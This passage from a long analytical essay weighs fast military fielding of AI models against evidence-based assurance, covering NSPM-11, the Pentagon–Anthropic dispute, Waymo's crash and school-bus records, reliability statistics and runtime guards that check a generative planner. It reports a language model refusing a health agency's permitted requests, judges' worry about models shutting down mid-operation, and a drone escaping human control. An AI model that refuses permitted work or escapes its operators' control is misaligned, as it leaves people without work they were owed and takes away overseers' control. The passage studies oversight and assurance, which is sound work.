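On 5 June 2026 President Trump took a similar line for all national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial products, assurance and accountability. Under the adoption pillar, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Under the assurance pillar, they must ensure that AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Trump defined reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", but set no acceptable failure rate. He gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods, and 90 days to plan computing facilities and an AI test range, if money is available. He also ordered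 an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

Readers disagree about how to interpret this. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the passages on civil liberties as "lip service". But Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025. The first reading fits the dates better, because the 30-day rule was already five months old when Trump asked for testing methods. Still, Trump made assurance a goal, whereas Hegseth had mentioned formal testing only as an obstacle.

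### The case for speed

Supporters of fast fielding first argue that rivals will not wait. Trump wrote that competitors deploy autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If an enemy's staff can plan a strike in minutes and an American staff needs hours, the Americans may lose people while their software is still in testing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, said in remarks published by George Washington University that four companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI. He said the department was "just catching up".

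Rapid progress strengthens this argument. If errors at some task halved with each year's models, a year-long approval process would leave soldiers using a model with about twice the error rate of the newest one. But a new model is not always better at a given task, and someone has to test it to find out.

Delay can also cost lives directly. Trump expects AI to protect troops and to allow more precise operations that harm fewer civilians. Let B be the benefit of using a model for one month, m the number of months that further testing would take, and H the expected harm from faults that the testing would have found. Fielding the model now is better when

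B × m > H

H is small for a model that drafts memos, so even a modest benefit justifies a quick release. H may be very large for a model that ranks targets, because one fault can affect hundreds of recommendations. Hegseth's sentence about imperfect alignment implies that the left side is larger across the whole department. He doesn't estimate either side, and armed forces publish too little for outsiders to do so.

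The best argument for this view is that use reveals faults that developers miss. Cummings's crash data support it, since the most common types of crash had surprised the companies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a smaller example. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

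Critics of fast fielding often want a person to approve whatever a model proposes. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter argued in Foreign Affairs in December 2024 that such control is often an illusion. In their view, the models in autonomous weapons are often too complex for even well-trained operators to supervise, and armed forces plan to use so many of these weapons, at such speed, that nobody could intervene meaningfully. If they are right, requiring human approval slows an armed force without making it much safer, which supports the Pentagon's view. But fielding imperfect models relies on people to catch the first failures, so the Pentagon's policy would also lose one of its safeguards.

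The argument from competition is also weak because it provides no evidence that any particular model is ready. It applies equally to a model that is wrong once in 10,000 decisions and to one that is wrong once in ten, and Chinese or Russian officials could make the same argument. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that the Pentagon needed to clear away old barriers, but argue that military advantage depends on how broadly a force integrates a technology, not on who fields the most advanced version first. If they are right, getting a model a few months late matters less than whether thousands of units can use it well.

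It is less clear how far other governments share the Pentagon's view. Boulanin expects China and Russia to refuse a pause, but that is a forecast. Some evidence comes from the talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (Holland Michel, 2026) describes these talks as a dozen years of "widening circles". In November 2026 the governments agreed to start developing rules but left open whether the rules would be binding. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reported that the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement and that Russia had also resisted binding rules. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and a government could support strict rules for those weapons while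 giving language models to its planners as quickly as the Pentagon does.

### Anthropic's refusal

Hegseth's strategy also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used it through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

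Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended both in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (26 February 2026). He wrote that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which select and attack targets with no person involved. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. Amodei therefore agrees with Cummings only about fully autonomous weapons. He supports partly autonomous ones and is content for Claude to help plan operations. Heidy Khlaaf objects that arguments about a company's "red lines" distract from the inaccuracy of generative models, which also affects targeting tools that keep a person involved.

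The Pentagon's reply was about who should decide how the military uses Claude. On 27 February Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose and accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He did not dispute what Amodei had written about reliability. Three days earlier, in a meeting with the company, he had called its concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Even so, the restriction could matter to a commander. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a tool that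 missions depend on.

Also on 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the military. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and formally did so on 3 March. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and courts have reached opposite results on them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals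 court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear it.

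Katsas's worry is only partly justified. The government did not dispute in Lin's court that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it runs on military systems. The restrictions existed only in the contract. But training can make a model refuse a request, as the public health agency found, and a refusal during an operation could be dangerous. Testers can look for such refusals before deployment, so this danger is a reason to test more.

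The appeals judges also made a version of Cummings's complaint about Anthropic's model. At the hearing in May, Katsas called it "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in Lin's court that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other black-box model. Any objection to Claude's unpredictability therefore applies equally to the models that replace it. Claude does differ in that the government distrusts its maker, but that distrust is not evidence of how often any model makes mistakes.

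The Pentagon was already bringing in replacements. On 1 May it increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By September it was preparing to move all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, and it had begun deploying versions of frontier models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Tuning changes a model, so test results for the public version may not hold for the military one.

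### When use teaches something

An organisation learns from using a model only if its staff detect the model's errors and report them to someone who can correct them. The organisation must also be able to tolerate the first failures.

Some errors, such as refusals, are obvious at once. Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* describes another such failure, in a recent US Navy test where a drone escaped human control for three minutes and capsized a tugboat. But an invented detail in an intelligence summary looks just like a true one. If aircraft destroy the wrong building on a model's advice, the unit may record the strike as a success.

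Suppose a model makes errors at a rate e, its users notice a share d of them, and they report a share r of those they notice. Then

recorded error rate = e × d × r

If the model errs once in 100 outputs, and its users notice half of the errors and report a fifth of those, the records will show one error in 1,000. The recorded rate could fall after an update because the model has improved or because its mistakes have become more convincing. Telling these apart requires thoroughly checking a random sample of outputs, including those nobody reported.

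Military secrecy makes reporting harder. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the department uses Claude. The people able to retrain the model therefore learn of an error only if the department tells them. They also cannot patch a model like ordinary software, and must train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil Task Force could help, because it places AI experts inside operational units for a 180-day pilot (Collins 2026). They would be well placed to notice errors, although their stated job is to speed up adoption. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors (Vincent 2026).

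Other decisions make errors less likely to be found. The Pentagon has cut its independent weapons-testing office and stopped publishing the office's reports (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). GAO has warned that weapons now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

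Suppliers have reason to keep quiet as well. In the memo that justified the designation, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations. The court record does not show whether the executive who raised the question doubted Claude's ability to do the task or objected on legal or moral grounds, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. A supplier that suspects its model is failing must now consider how the Pentagon will take its questions. Trump's memorandum adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with his policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) flagged this clause for AI vendors.

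How much harm a first failure does depends on the use. Hegseth wants to copy commercial AI, in which small teams compete and release quickly, but a commercial user who gets a bad answer can usually complain and try again. Armed forces could also recover from the early drone crashes that Cummings describes. But a mistaken strike is irreversible, and an enemy who discovers a model's weakness can exploit it before anyone corrects it. Armed forces could reduce the harm by running the model alongside the existing staff, comparing its proposals with theirs, and acting only on the staff's. This would reveal many errors before they could do harm. Hegseth's strategy allows such trials, but the department rewards projects for deployment speed and usage, and a model on trial scores poorly on both.

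### What fits into thirty days

Hegseth set a deadline for putting models into service but not for retiring them, so users could in principle keep a model long enough to learn its faults. But he also rejects using models that are months old. If each of eight vendors released two major models a year, evaluators would receive a new one about every 23 days and would have to test it for every job it might do.

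According to Lin's order, cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new Claude model's security before it entered service and gave it prompts that imitated real tasks. They compared its behaviour with earlier baselines and with human responses. A month may be enough for this evaluation if the evaluators have the prompts and correct answers ready, but it is much too short for learning from combat. Investigators can need months to establish whom a strike killed, and by then the unit may be using another model to which their findings may not apply. The count of error-free trials also starts again with each release.

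Kane and Chaudhry think the main shortage is in the capacity to evaluate models. They write that the Pentagon went from one vendor to eight without a matching increase in evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity. They also think haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has worked out how it fails. The Pentagon office that oversees responsible use of AI is also short of staff, with only three of its ten posts filled by February, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

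Some of their criticism goes too far. They write that Trump's memorandum requires deployment within a month, but Hegseth set that deadline. They also say Trump did not identify an office responsible for assurance. He gave no single office the job of evaluating each model, and no money for it, but he did order the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods. The hallucination rates they cite, 27 to 85 per cent on short factual questions, come from an April 2025 paper and describe older models.

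Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of his seven priority projects within six months. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon missed that July deadline and, as of August, had said nothing about the projects' status. The projects may still succeed, but the case for fielding early rests on what armed forces learn from use, and the public has not yet seen any of those lessons.

The Pentagon has also struggled to move as fast as Hegseth wants. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August 2026, more than eight months after the portal opened. The delay may have given evaluators more time, but if contracts or security approvals caused it, nobody learned anything about the models' errors by waiting.

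Quick release is reasonable for office tools like these, because users can check a draft and mistakes do little harm. Hegseth applies the same deadline to models that help plan strikes, where errors are harder to detect and do far more harm. He is now pressing for speed in autonomous weapons too. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later Pentagon officials set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If the command puts generative models in charge of such weapons, it will need evidence from trials before the first operational use, because errors discovered afterwards may already have killed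 people.

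## The view that a self-driving car should be judged by its record on the road

Driverless cars have a public record that military models lack, and one company, Waymo, has driven far enough for a serious comparison with human drivers. Some people in road safety think such comparisons should decide whether the cars are considered safe. They argue that if a fleet crashes less than human drivers do over enough miles, it is safer, and nobody needs to understand how its software works. Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video.

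Medicine offers a precedent. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and regulators still approve drugs mainly on the results of trials. A road record also includes failures that engineers did not foresee and a hazard analysis therefore leaves out. Waymo also cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

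Waymo relies less on the road record than the view's firmest supporters do. It uses its safety case to decide in advance whether a software release is safe enough, and the crash comparison as a check afterward.

### Crash rates so far

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. In September Waymo called the data "unequivocal". Its percentages imply that the cars had 183 crashes that injured someone, 82 per cent fewer than the 1,024 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. They also imply 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers.

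The reduction varies a good deal with the type of crash:

| Injury crashes by type | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total. Any injuries from the phantom braking that worries Cummings would mostly be in this category, and even here the cars do better than human drivers.

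Chance could account for part of these differences, so Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For 183 crashes the interval runs from about 157 to 212, which puts the reduction between 79 and 85 per cent. For three crashes it runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which puts the reduction in serious crashes between 85 and 99 per cent. These ranges leave out any error in the human benchmark, which is less certain than the count of Waymo's crashes.

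Waymo builds the benchmark from police reports and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. The government estimates that about 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city.

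The weighting matters most in San Francisco, where the cars' advantage depends heavily on which human drivers they are compared with. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues arrived at 1.27, because they included Oakland and the surrounding suburbs and did not correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67, which is 90 per cent below Waymo's benchmark but only 47 per cent below that of Teoh and colleagues. Waymo's benchmark is probably fairer, since its cars worked mostly in the dense city. In Phoenix the two benchmarks are closer, at 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction for unreported crashes alone explains the gap.

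Teoh and colleagues provide the main independent check. They left out 78 per cent of the reported crashes as too minor for a person to report to the police. Over 50 million miles, they found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than the human rate (confidence interval 60 to 75 per cent). It was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure means little because it is based on two crashes. They add that a lower crash rate than human drivers does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive.

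Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because a crash then has fewer people to injure, however well or badly the car was driving. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in that study, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82 per cent.

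Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. In a study of 25 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was limited to people driving recent car models. Waymo had a stake in the outcome, but three methods with different weaknesses now indicate that its cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

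No other American fleet allows the same comparison, because Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and no federal rule requires others to do so. Tesla publishes crash rates for customers' cars running its software, but a person supervises the driving, so the rates reflect the person and the software together. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), limits his conclusion accordingly, calling Waymo's cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

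### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Injury crashes are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer, so a fleet needs far more miles to show anything about them. The calculation for brake failures also works for miles. To claim with confidence C that the rate of fatal crashes is below r per mile, a fleet must drive n miles without one, where

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is 3.00, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

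The human rate has since changed. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The distance needed is 272 million miles at the 2025 rate and 294 million at the 2026 rate. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of both even if nobody had died.

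People have died in crashes involving its cars, however. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. The Waymo did nothing wrong. But the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers whom someone else hit, so a fair comparison has to count this crash too. After k fatal crashes, the upper bound on the rate comes from solving

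Σ (from i = 0 to k) e^(−m) m^i / i! = 1 − C

for m and dividing by the miles driven. At 95 per cent confidence m is 3.00 for no fatal crashes, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three.

The choice of human rate also matters here. The national figure counts people killed on all roads, including freeways. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national figure. The table uses both rates and treats each fatal crash as one death.

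| Fatal crashes | Upper bound after 271.3 million miles (per 100 million) | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.02 | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 294 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 465 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 617 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 760 million | 352 million |

Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately. It includes them in its category of serious injury or worse, which has three crashes so far, not counting cases where Waymo is still waiting for a police report. Waymo could claim a lower rate of fatal crashes than local drivers if it had had one, but not quite if it had had two. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths.

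A good fleet can also fail this test by bad luck. Cars exactly twice as safe as the national average would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one death in 294 million miles. Serious injuries are more practical to measure. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 per million miles, so about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Extending that result to deaths means assuming that the cars' serious crashes are no more likely to kill than human drivers' are. Waymo's figures lend this some support, since about 2 per cent of its injury crashes were serious, compared with about 6 per cent for human drivers.

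### Why testing runs out

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before driverless taxis existed. The usual target for software that keeps an airliner flying is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed that no practical test could confirm such a rate. By the formula above, it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer and 340 years on a thousand.

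Butler and Finelli also examined ways around this. Engineers can extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs, but to reach such low rates they would still have to observe the software for far too long. They can also have separate teams write versions of a program, let the versions vote, and multiply their failure probabilities. But that calculation requires the versions to fail independently, and experiments had shown that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes about as long as testing the whole system.

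Statistical testing is just about feasible for a large robotaxi fleet, though it never was for flight software. At 30 miles per hour, a road death rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles is about three deaths per ten million hours, some 300 times the airliner target. Thousands of cars can also accumulate hours at once.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London approached the problem through belief. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they asked what an engineer should expect after t hours without a failure. If the engineer starts with no opinion and treats every failure rate as equally plausible, the chance of surviving another s hours is

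t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of running another 1,000 hours without one is one half, and the chance of running another billion is about one in a million. Anyone who claims extreme reliability after a short test is therefore relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes that earlier belief explicit. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied it to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In a simple version, the assessor makes just one statement before any driving, which is a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement. The assessor then works with the set least favourable to the car, in which the rate is either exactly ε or just above the permitted limit p. After n miles without a failure,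 the confidence that the car meets the limit is at least

θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Suppose the limit is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles and the goal is a tenth of that. An assessor who starts 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal needs 81 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit. One who starts at 50 per cent needs 321 million, more than the simple formula requires, and one who starts at 10 per cent needs 560 million.

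Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the driving. For a brake controller, that evidence can come from code reviews and traceable requirements. Both are mostly unavailable for a large neural network, so its developers have to rely more on tests and on the records of earlier versions.

### A fault that did not show in the crash rate

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause.

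Waymo's software had a feature that keeps the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classed a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car moved off. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that one car in Austin did so while a student was crossing the street.

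The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such cases and found the cause. They installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and the company filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The fault added nothing to any crash statistic because nobody was hit. Even an injured child would have been hard to notice in those statistics, although parents and regulators would rightly have seen the injury as a serious failure. At Waymo's average rate, 20 million miles produce about 13 injury crashes, and chance alone commonly moves that number up or down by four. The problem became known because Waymo monitored its cars and the school district kept its own count. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025),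 a November email from NHTSA to Waymo, cited 19 incidents that the district had documented.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company by saying it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Human drivers set a low standard here. Federal accident investigators report in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that six vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026, and that only one was a Waymo. But if Waymo had aimed only to beat human drivers, it could have left in place a fault that its engineers could diagnose and address within weeks.

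The fix did not end the violations. The school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In the January case, the car stopped correctly and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active, but the worker wrongly answered no and the car drove past. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

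This episode weakens the claim that nobody needs to understand the software. Waymo's earlier driving record could not have revealed the fault, because it appeared only with the August release. A count of violations then showed that something was wrong, but engineers had to work out how the new predictions affected the older feature before they could correct it. Waymo's software had a separate feature for them to examine. If a single network turned video directly into a path, they might have nothing comparable to inspect and might only be able to retrain the network and count violations again.

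### What carries over to a new planner

A driving record is evidence only about the software that produced it. Waymo combines results from all its software releases, so its figures do not show how many of the 271.3 million miles a generative planner drove. The low crash rate is good evidence about the service as a whole, but it cannot yet show whether a generative planner is safer or more dangerous than the one it replaced.

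Some evidence still applies after a change of planner. The brakes and laser sensors work as before, and engineers can replay past near-misses in simulation to see what the new planner would have done. They can also use the old planner's record in a formal argument about the new one, an approach that Littlewood, Strigini and two colleagues studied in *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-Based System is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One* (2020). In the simplest case, suppose the old planner's record gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below the limit, and engineers are 90 per cent confident that the new planner is no worse. They can then be at least 95 + 90 − 100 = 85 per cent confident that the new planner meets the limit.

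The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Waymo's engineers presumably expected the new prediction method in the August release to be an improvement, and on average it may have been. A generative planner is a larger change, and its effects on the rest of the software may be harder to foresee.

Developers can limit the danger by giving the new planner to a small part of the fleet first. If it doubled the rate of injury crashes, they would need roughly 13 million miles of driving to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so a trial on a tenth of its fleet would take months. The August release began to be replaced after only 11 weeks. A company that wants statistical evidence about each planner therefore has to change it less often, or accept that it will learn about common crashes but very little about rare ones.

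The record also depends on where the cars drove. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five areas, none of which gets much snow. In July 2026 the company was preparing to run driverless cars in Denver, which gets a lot of it. The figures also leave out freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* describes a recall of Waymo's software because of the danger of cars driving at speed through freeway construction zones. The record reflects the work of remote staff as well as the software, as the January school bus case shows. If Waymo halved the number of remote staff or assigned them twice as many cars, the old crash rate might no longer apply.

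A self-driving car's road record is strong evidence of its safety as long as the software, the territory and the remote help change slowly. Each large change weakens that evidence, and replacing the planner is among the largest changes a company can make.

### Trial counts for weapons

The same formula applies to a model that identifies targets, with trials in place of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need −ln(0.05) / 0.001, or about 3,000 trials without an error. One error raises the total to about 4,740 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a list of about 1,000 targets, like the one Claude helped generate on the first day of the Iran campaign, would contain one wrong target on average.

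The trials must also be independent. Three thousand frames of video from one flight are close to a single trial, because the same haze or camouflage affects all of them. If testers take m images from each flight and the errors within a flight have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 100 flights, 30 images from each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 images are worth about 194. If the model makes no errors on them, the testers can claim only that its error rate is below about 1.5 per cent, which is 15 times the target.

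Representative trials are even harder to obtain. Companies can test robotaxis in ordinary traffic, but testers of a targeting model have to guess where the next war will be and how the enemy will hide or disguise its forces. They also need to know what was in each picture, which is easy on a test range but often impossible after a strike. An enemy will repeat any disguise that fools the model, so the error rate can rise after the test even if nobody changes the model.

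Each release needs its own 3,000 error-free trials for a single task, so 16 new models a year would require 48,000. Under Hegseth's 30-day rule, testers would have to complete about 100 trials a day for each model. They could reuse the same 3,000 cases, but only if vendors never saw them, because a perfect score on cases that developers used to tune a model doesn't show how it will do on new ones.

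Earlier evidence could reduce the number of trials needed. Under the conservative Bayesian formula, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that a model errs less than once in 10,000 cases needs only about 830 error-free trials to become 95 per cent confident that it errs at most once in 1,000 cases. The initial confidence would be reasonable if the previous model had passed a full set of trials and the vendor had made a small, well-understood change. It is much harder to defend when the vendor has trained a new model from scratch.

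Armed forces that wanted to apply the robotaxi standard would also need a human benchmark. Waymo can compare its cars with millions of human drivers because police record their crashes. Few armed forces publish how often their analysts misidentify a target, and many of those mistakes are never discovered. Without that error rate, an official who says a model is more accurate than the staff it assists has no basis for the comparison.

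## The view that a generative model is acceptable if checked components limit what it can do

A driving record is much weaker evidence of safety once a company replaces the planner. Some safety engineers would avoid this problem by basing the safety case on a part that changes less often. They would put a small runtime guard between the generative model and the brakes or the weapon, and prove that the guard works rather than the model. The fullest statement of this view is Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), a report for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

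Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to assume that the model will sometimes fail and to surround it with simpler parts that catch the failures, rather than rely on careful training, tuning and testing to make the model itself reliable. They argue that testing alone cannot confirm very low failure rates, and that nobody understands large neural networks well enough to supply the missing evidence. They welcome better training but give it little credit in the safety argument. Thirumalai, the Waymo executive, similarly told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

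### How a guard stops a car

The usual design is called Simplex. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. In a car, it has to stop the vehicle safely but does not have to navigate a city.

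Suppose a car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) on a dry street, and a van has stopped 20 metres ahead. The generative model wrongly predicts that the van is about to pull away. It proposes a path straight ahead at constant speed, as a list of points a tenth of a second apart. Before any of this reaches the steering or brakes, a conventional program runs three tests:

- **Speed.** The program divides the distance between neighbouring points by a tenth of a second. The points are 1.2 metres apart, so the speed is 12 metres per second, which is under the limit of 50 km/h.
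- **Road limits.** It places the car's outline at each point and compares it with the edges of the lane on a stored map. The path stays in the lane.
- **Distance.** It calculates whether the car could still stop behind the van after taking the next step.

For the distance test, the program needs the stopping distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

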